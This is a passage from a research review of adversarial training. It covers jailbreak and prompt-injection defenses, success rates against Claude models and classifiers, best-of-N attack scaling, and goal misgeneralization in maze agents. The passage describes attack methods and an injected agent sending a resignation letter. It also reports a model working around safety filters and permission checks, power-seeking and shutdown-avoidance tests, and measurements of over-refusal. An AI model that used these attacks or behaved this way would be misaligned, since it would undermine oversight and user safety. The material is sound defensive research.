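A fixed collection of simple attacks much like Meta-SecAlign's gave far more protection when the feedback was better, so the choice of attacks can't be the whole reason that Meta-SecAlign failed. SecPO's PISmith figure is lower than SecOPD's, so stronger attacks may have helped further, but the two methods also use different losses.

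Generating new attacks during training doesn't guarantee broad protection either. Zou and colleagues tested R2D2, a model that other researchers had trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against it only 7.8% of the time, but two attacks that rewrite whole requests succeeded 60% and 69% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar problem with an attacker that learns. The attacker mostly produced variations on two templates, and after training on them, a model became slightly more vulnerable to an unfamiliar family of attacks, whose success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An attacker rewarded only for winning has little reason to look for another method once one works. Redwood's contractors had also kept returning to a few favorite tactics, and the Go attackers to rings.

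The new defenses' low rates also warrant some caution. SecPO's 8.8% is 7 cases out of 80, which is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 17%. The attackers behind these figures were all automated, and in Nasr and colleagues' contest, people did better than the search attack. Peng and colleagues expect that more advanced attacks may break their model.

### Does scale favor the attacker or the defender?

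In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam, using language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size.

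Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each round used more. When they started out more robust than small models, they kept that lead but didn't increase it.

To compare the two sides, the researchers measured how much compute $A$ an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after the defender had spent compute $D$ on adversarial training. For a model of fixed size, the relationship was roughly

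$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

Doubling the defender's compute multiplies the compute the attacker needs by $2^s$, which is less than two. If $s$ were 0.5, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to make the attacker use twice as much. So when both sides double their compute, the attacker gains. The gap narrowed as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of large enough models might eventually have the advantage. This suggestion is extrapolated from classifiers and assumes that the attacker uses the kind of attack the model trained against.

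The models were trained against attacks that added text at the end of a message, and they were less robust when the attacker put the text elsewhere. When the attacker inserted it slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the attacker put it at the beginning, models of every size lost most of their robustness.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) extends this work to jailbreaks of chat models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. Attacking larger models took more compute, partly because each query did, but the models were not correspondingly harder to jailbreak.

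### The cost to ordinary users

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, so a low attack success rate means little without the rate of wrongly refused requests. When Zou and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers on harmless requests from real conversations, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for a Mistral model and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. A chatbot's user gets no answer when a harmless request is refused, whereas Redwood's generator could write another sentence when the filter rejected a harmless one.

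Studies of prompt injection usually measure a defense's effect on usefulness by completed tasks instead of refusals, and the results have varied widely. Meta-SecAlign's predecessor, SecAlign, always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data. A 70-billion-parameter model trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in AgentDojo was often the user's own request. It completed 6.2% of the tasks, down from 59.8% without the defense. Meta-SecAlign's developers put about half the planted instructions at the beginning and had the model write the training answers, and the completion rate rose to 84.5%.

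The newer defenses do little harm to average performance. On AgentDojo without attacks, Qwen3.6-27B completed 89.7% of tasks before SecPO's training and 90.7% afterwards. GRPO was more secure than Meta-SecAlign, but completion fell from 92.8% to 82.5%. A defended model can also start failing on some problems even when its average score rises. SecOPD slightly raised the model's score on a set of math problems, but Peng and colleagues found 46 that only the undefended model had solved. Only four of these failures came from bad mathematics. In 20, the defended model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer.

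### Is an unlimited attacker a fair test?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense works, not how much time and computing power it takes to break. Developers might object that no defense could survive an attacker with unlimited amounts of both, but security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the system and has ample resources. The team accepts that a defense can rely solely on the computation needed to break it, as encryption does, provided that amount is beyond the reach of current technology. They don't think a defense meets this standard if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

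In any case, the objection applies only weakly to their prompt-injection results, because the query budgets were small. Half of the successful searches against Meta-SecAlign needed no more than 37 queries. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) allowed at most ten rounds of queries, and their attacks still succeeded about 92% of the time on average. However, the defenses they attacked were mainly detectors and added instructions.

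A stronger objection is that the attacker in the *SecPO* tests knows the user's request and the surrounding data, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is generous. Someone who plants text on a web page often cannot see what the user asked or how the model responded, so a typical real attack should succeed less often than these figures suggest. But anyone can download Meta-SecAlign's weights, test attacks privately on likely requests, and plant only the ones that worked.

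## Jailbreaks of deployed models and how rare failures add up

Companies that run chatbots and agents have to defend their models again with every release, whereas research teams usually defend a model once and publish the result. The companies' own testers, paid outsiders and the public find new attacks, which the companies use to train the next model or to improve the filters around the current one. The evidence on how well this works comes from system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with a new model), government testers and a few independent studies.

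### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that work across a range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says testers found one in every system they tried, though the effort varied widely. Experts needed 10 minutes to get past one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, but over 7 hours for another released six months later. A publicly known attack worked on the earlier model, while the testers had to invent one for the later model. The two attacks worked about equally well.

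The later model could therefore still be jailbroken, but doing so took longer. The improvement was uneven, and UK AISI often found jailbreaks for the same model much more easily for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack contest, capability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in robustness. AISI thinks the main factor in robustness is how much work a developer puts into its defenses.

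The 40-fold increase in effort does not measure adversarial training alone. Over the same period, companies also introduced new safety training and separate monitoring models, and fixed reported jailbreaks faster. AISI does not estimate how much each change contributed. The effort required also depends on the testers' access. Anthropic gave government testers direct access to its filters' scores and says this sped up their search, so an outsider without those scores would presumably need more time to break the same system.

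### Three Claude models under the same attacks

Successive models are easier to compare when one team attacks them all in the same way, as Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence did in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The original June version covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1, which came out in September. An attacker model tried to get each Claude model to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

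| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| Persuasion, one try | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search (adaptive) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion and tree search together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Prompts answered in those two tests | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

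The static attacks, which use well-known disguises, almost never worked. In 46,956 attempts on each model, Franco got 80 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 17 from Fable 5. Tree search, in which the attacker revises its prompts based on the answers it receives, worked on 5 to 9 percent of requests. More than half of the tree-search successes against Fable 5.1 came at the first step.

Fable 5's combined jailbreak rate was less than half that of Opus 4.8, but the rate for the newest model, Fable 5.1, was three times that of Fable 5. Much of the increase came from persuasion, in which the attacker sends a single persuasively framed prompt. But on requests involving child safety, tree search succeeded less often against Fable 5.1 (5.5%) than against Fable 5 (10.2%).

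For Fable 5.1, Franco used a newer attacker model, which could explain part of the increase. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about evenly across methods and should not have lowered it on child safety. The argument about methods is not fully convincing, because an attacker's writing skill matters more when it gets only one try. But Anthropic's own tests also found an increase. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Franco is confident that persuasion became more effective but not about how much, and the evidence supports that level of confidence.

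### Refusal rates and robustness

Fable 5's attack success rate was low partly because it replied to only 56% of the prompts in the persuasion and tree-search tests. An empty reply cannot be harmful, so a model that declines half of all prompts will look robust even if attackers can easily mislead it on the other half.

Among the prompts that each model answered, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Nearly all of Fable 5's advantage under tree search therefore came from answering less often. Counting only answered prompts hardly changes the results for persuasion, where Fable 5 was harder to mislead than the other two models.

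Refusals prevent harm, so the unadjusted rate is the right one for counting harmful answers, but it can be misleading when developers compare versions. If customers complain about needless refusals and the next model answers twice as many prompts, its attack success rate could double even though attackers find it no easier to mislead. The adjusted rates are only a rough guide because each model answered a different set of prompts.

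Some of the empty replies may also have come from filters rather than the model. Anthropic runs Fable 5 behind separate filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. In Franco's tests, attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.3% against Fable 5 and 1.2% against Fable 5.1. These figures don't establish whether the model's training or the filters caused the difference.

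### Filters around the model

Anthropic's filters, called constitutional classifiers, are separate from the model that writes the answer and can stop a response partway through. Developers write a list of principles (the constitution) that sets out permitted and forbidden content, use a language model to produce examples, and train the classifiers on those examples. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the training data for the first version also included jailbreak attempts from automated attackers, which made it a form of adversarial training.

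Anthropic tests the classifiers by paying outsiders to attack them. One program offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four versions of the classifiers. Attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They succeeded on a question if the answer met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability.

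| Version | Model protected | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter with internal probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

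The first version in the table examined the model's output without the user's message, and attackers found ways to make harmful answers look innocent on their own. Later versions examine both together. The newest starts with a probe, a classifier that takes very little computation and reads the protected model's internal activity. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier for a second check. This system adds 3.5% as much computation as the first version did.

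Four attacks got that first version to answer all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack did this to the second version, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants found no such attack on the third, but experts outside the bounty program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the fourth and newest version without finding one. It may still be vulnerable, since participants also missed what the outside experts found in the third.

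The counts are also small. If the newest version were no better than the first, it would still have about a 12 percent chance of showing at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The protected models differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounty terms between some tests. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of protected model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

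Developers can repair a filter without retraining the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone until July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures resistance to a known attack, so it does not show how the classifier would handle an attacker who adapts. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

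Anthropic considered the bypass minor because older and weaker models could find the same software flaws. At that point it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours looking for one. But it thinks making any model fully robust is "probably impossible". The company has since proposed a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks by what an attacker gains, how many tasks the attack works on, and how easy it is to obtain and use, none of which attack success rates measure. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak at the top of the scale.

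### Repeated hardening of browsing agents

An agent that reads web pages and email is constantly at risk of prompt injection, because strangers can write the text it reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle of attack and retraining for the agent in the Atlas browser. The attacker is a language model that learns from its successes and failures. It can test a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

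After this attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and released it to all Atlas users. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI published no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much a round of retraining helps. The company expects to keep finding attacks and retraining for years, and says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

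Anthropic published figures when it released Claude Opus 4.5. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the table shows the share of all attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

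These figures distinguish the model's effect from that of its safeguards better than most. The old safeguards achieved little with any of the four models, but the improved ones, which include classifiers that scan incoming text, cut the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4.5 about sevenfold. Without safeguards, replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 cut the rate by about 40 percent. Anthropic trains its models to ignore instructions planted in simulated web pages, but the two models also differ in other ways, so that training may not account for the whole reduction.

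Later models did better still. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browsing agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The September system card described Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. But the same model did somewhat worse on single harmful requests, so progress against prompt injection need not carry over to jailbreaks.

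### How success grows with attempts

An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts it covers. VentureBeat reports figures from a February 2026 Anthropic system card for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

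If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, at least one success in 200 attempts would be almost certain. The actual success rate after 200 attempts is lower because some cases are much harder than others. Attackers succeed quickly on the easy cases, and the later attempts are made on cases that may have only a tiny chance of success.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured this pattern on 159 harmful requests. Their program sent random variations of each request until the model gave a harmful answer or the program reached its limit. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, without variations, worked for 0.6% of requests. With a limit of 100 variations the rate was 41%, and with a limit of 10,000 it was 78%. A model defended with Circuit Breakers had complied with an average of 3.8% of requests in its developers' tests, but the rate reached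 52% with 10,000 attempts per request.

The results roughly followed a power law:

$$-\ln(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

Here ASR is the share of requests for which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds. The two rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$. With these values, the formula predicts an ASR of about 62% after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000. Each further tenfold increase in attempts adds fewer successes, but the predicted ASR still approaches 100%.

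When Hughes and colleagues used results from the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 attempts, they were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points. Predictions for many more attempts are less reliable. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success rates do not follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent speed-up at large $N$ to the limited size of the datasets. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the attempts must be genuinely different. Repeating a prompt 100 times is no better than trying it once if the model always gives the same answer.

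The models in the Hughes study date from 2024, and newer ones are harder to attack. Success rates still depend on how many attempts the attacker makes, so a 2.0% rate after 15 attempts is weak evidence about the rate after 200.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Rare failures also add up without an attacker. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started other agents with such checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. In them, the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

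A developer would like to predict such failures before release, but a test may contain only a thousand queries, while the public will send billions. Language models answer partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer the first time might get a harmful one on the 500th try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated the probability $p$ of a harmful answer to each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular one. These estimates reveal differences in risk among queries that would all pass an ordinary test.

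They then looked at how the highest probabilities grow as the set of queries gets larger. Let $p_n$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests, and their data roughly confirmed, that

$$-\ln p_n = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted them to the ten riskiest queries in a test and extended the curve to larger $n$.

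Suppose a developer studies 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has at least a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful answer, and that the riskiest has a 1 percent chance. As $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000, $-\ln p_n$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a drop of one third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in $n$, the forecast is as follows.

| One query in | $-\ln p_n$ | Chance of a harmful answer |
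|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

If the same curve describes all the queries, 100,000 queries of the same kind, each asked once, would produce about seven harmful answers. But asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would produce none about 95 percent of the time, so the developer might conclude that the model is safe.

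Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one failure, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The method can therefore warn of a problem early, but it can't give a precise failure rate.

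The team also used it to forecast misaligned actions. They gave a Claude model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions and had it answer multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

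All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt, or people who use the model in new settings. Like importance sampling, the method also has trouble predicting behavior that appears only in situations unlike any in the test.

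## Game agents with a known proxy goal

Researchers who train agents in small video games can count the training situations that would reveal a wrong goal, whereas the developers of a commercial language model don't know every goal it has learned and so cannot. The researchers build levels where two goals lead to the same behavior, decide how often the goals will lead to different behavior, and watch what the trained agent does when they differ. These agents have no concept of being in training, so they resemble Carlsmith's plain gold-seeker rather than his training gamers.

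### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for touching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers later placed the coin at random, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

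The reward was correct in every training level, but running to the right earned it as reliably as seeking the coin did and was apparently easier to learn. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Random placement in 2% of levels, the smallest share they tried, greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the coin experiment with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to find coins everywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large region around the corner.

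Even in these simple games, the proxy may not be exactly the one the researchers had in mind. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the agent could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going right all 114 times the agent got there. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

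### Regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how rare situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal can be before ordinary training fails, and whether an attacker can make up for their rarity. In the main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish the two goals, and most of them do.

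Their attacker looks for levels with high regret, the gap between what the agent earns and what the best possible agent would earn in the same level:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing moves), and $V$ is its expected reward under the intended goal. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, reduced by 0.1 percent for each step it takes. If the cheese is 20 steps away, the highest reward it can get is about 0.98. A mouse that goes to the empty corner and stays there gets nothing, so its regret is about 0.98.

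An attacker that looked only for low returns would choose mazes in which walls cut off the cheese. Regret is zero in such a maze, because no mouse could do better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested this simpler attacker, and about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable, compared with 18% of ordinary training mazes. Agents trained with it did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

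### Two theorems

Ordinary training draws levels from a fixed distribution and raises the average return, on a scale from 0 to 1. It never reaches the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best as a possible outcome. In each distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short on the intended goal. These levels make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a share $\beta$ of those in later use.

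They prove that if $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in later use satisfies both of these conditions:

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\geq \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\varepsilon$$

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}})< \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}})-\beta C$$

The symbol $\Lambda$ stands for a distribution of levels. The policy appears near-optimal in training but can perform much worse afterwards.

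Suppose one training maze in 1,000 is distinguishing, so $\alpha = 0.001$, and the slack is $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A mouse that always heads for the corner does as well as possible in 999 mazes and loses at most 1 in the remaining one. Its average loss is at most 0.001, a tenth of the slack. If every later maze is distinguishing and $C$ is 0.9, the same mouse loses more than 0.9 per maze.

Regret is never negative, so a policy within the slack $\varepsilon$ can have an average regret of at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$ on distinguishing levels, where $\alpha$ is the share of such levels. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, that limit is 10, which is no constraint because the largest possible loss is 1. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the mouse could still lose half the available return on those levels, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, a tenth. The theorem proves only that a proxy-seeking policy can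 pass. Which passing policy training finds depends on what the agent learns most easily.

For the second theorem, an attacker picks the distribution of levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and training tries to make that highest regret as small as possible. This objective is called minimax regret. A policy counts as near-optimal if

$$\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\leq \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon$$

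The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy could do perfectly in every level, and the minimum on the right is zero. A near-optimal policy therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution whatever:

$$V(\pi;\Lambda)\geq \max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon \quad\text{for every }\Lambda$$

The guarantee no longer depends on the share $\alpha$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average, even if every later maze is distinguishing. The corner-seeking mouse fails the test because of a single maze. The guarantee still allows rare failures. A mouse that chooses its moves partly at random could miss cheese 20 steps away about 1 percent of the time.

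The proof is short because it assumes a very strong attacker, one that can consider every level the agent might meet and pick the worst. If the attacker only comes within $\eta$ of the worst distribution, the bound loosens to $\varepsilon+\eta$. The bound also loosens if the agent cannot see everything that matters, because two levels may then look identical but require different moves, and no policy can be perfect in both.

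### Random sampling against a regret-seeking attacker

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze games. In the third, training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense, but test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the share at which agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the intended goal.

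| Game | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and still reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing levels, so they failed because they had the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill.

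The table and the 2% that helped in CoinRun show that no single share is enough for every task. One reason is that some proxies are easier to learn than others. In the dish game, the agent received the maze as a stack of grids, with the cheese marked on one grid and the dish on six. When the researchers marked the dish on only one grid, random sampling worked fairly well even at small shares.

The researchers extended the dish agents' training from the usual 200 million steps to 1.5 billion, which helped only a little. Agents gradually learned to go for the cheese when 0.1% of their training levels were distinguishing levels, but the extra training had much less effect when the share was lower.

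The researchers compared random sampling with two attackers. The simpler one, a form of prioritized level replay, draws new levels from the same source as ordinary training and estimates the agent's regret on each. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 for the agent to train on. The stronger one, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the results if they have high regret. In the main experiments these changes never moved the cheese, so ACCEL could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but once it had found a distinguishing level, it could fill the store with variations.

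In Cheese in the Corner, both attackers produced cheese-seeking mice with 1% distinguishing levels, and some versions needed fewer. ACCEL with exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze, worked in all three games at every positive share they tested, down to one level in 100,000. With their listed settings, a run of 200 million steps draws about 1.6 million new mazes, so only about 16 would be distinguishing at that lowest share. In the two cheese games, training with an attacker took about 80 minutes per run on one GPU, compared with 40 minutes for random sampling.

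Agents with high average returns still failed in some cases. The researchers tested one agent from each training method in a single maze, with the cheese placed in 122 positions. They found blind spots, positions where an agent that had otherwise learned to find the cheese did badly.

### Biased estimates of regret

Outside small mazes, the best possible return is usually impossible to compute. The more realistic version of each attacker therefore estimates regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level minus its current average return there. If the agent has never done well in a level, this estimate is low even when the true regret is high.

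This seems to have happened in Keys and Chests. When chests are scarce, an agent collecting keys rarely gets a high return by chance, so the levels that should have exposed it did not stand out. With estimated regret, the attackers picked distinguishing levels no more often than chance, and ACCEL's agents did worse than those trained on random levels. ACCEL multiplies high-scoring levels, which became a disadvantage when the scores were wrong.

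*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) identifies the same weakness in a similar regret estimate. That estimate needs at least one high-return run, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. The paper reports better results from averaging the estimated regret over the states in a run instead of estimating it only at the start.

Another approach, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses the gap between the two agents' scores to estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest something similar for their own attackers. But training then optimizes the gap, which is only a stand-in for regret, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists PAIRED as a case in which agents learned to collude.

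### Can training produce the distinguishing situations?

The attackers do not need to know the proxy goal, which gives them an advantage over a human tester, who has to think of cases such as gold cupcakes. But their search must include levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. When the training source contained no such levels, the attackers in the main experiments had nothing to select, and their agents learned the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, and we know only that training yields a capable agent that is optimal in those situations. The agent may then pursue the wrong goal elsewhere.

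Abdel Sadek and colleagues got around the problem by letting ACCEL move the cheese. ACCEL then created its own distinguishing levels and produced cheese-seeking mice even when the original source had no such levels. The range of levels the attacker could create therefore mattered more than which levels ordinary training included. The new levels also did not have to cover every case the mice would face later. When the researchers confined the cheese to a small region around the corner during training and tested with cheese anywhere, the attackers still succeeded in some cases, while random sampling did badly whatever the size of the region.

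Moving the cheese is a simple edit, but someone had to decide that edits could move it. For more realistic tasks, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest physics simulators and models that generate interactive worlds. They also expect more capable AI systems to be better attackers, although a more capable agent may also be better at telling a generated world from a real one.

Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models. In *SPADE* (2026), one language model designs training tasks for another and is rewarded more when the second can solve a task with a hint but not without one. The agent with the hint stands in for the best possible agent, so no separate opponent is needed. This method identifies tasks just beyond the agent's ability. The published tests cover mathematics, science, coding and reasoning puzzles, but not proxy goals. A model with a proxy goal might well pursue it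 with or without the hint, and the estimated regret would then be close to zero even on tasks that ought to expose the proxy goal.

### Is the reward right when the goals come apart?

The attacker measures regret with the training reward. If that reward function mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner in some unusual maze, a corner-seeking mouse would have no regret there, so the attacker would pass over the maze. Any training on it would strengthen the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such cases.

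A reward can also be correct but fail to cover the behavior that matters. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 math problems, which usually call for running code. In one version, every factual question carried a meaningless label that looked like a web-index entry. When the researchers attached the label to simple math problems after training, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label.

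The training reward depended only on the final answer, and a needless search rarely makes the answer to a math problem wrong. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it. An attacker that looked for high regret would therefore have found little of it on these problems, and adding them to training would have given the agent little incentive to stop the needless searches.

Yang and colleagues changed the reward instead. Another language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. The agent then searched on 0.2% of problems, with or without the label. This solution worked because the researchers already knew which behavior to judge. A developer who doesn't know the proxy would have to reward the right behavior in far more detail.

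### Removing a proxy after the agent has learned it

Most of these experiments mix distinguishing levels into training from the start, but developers may discover a proxy only after the agent has acquired it. An agent may learn the proxy first even when distinguishing levels are common. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a mouse with the cheese in the corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the maze in the rest. The mouse first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if it could. It went straight to the cheese only in the last phase.

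Their theory describes an idealized learner that trades performance against simplicity. After $n$ episodes, it favors the policy with the lowest value of roughly

$$n\,G+\lambda \ln n$$

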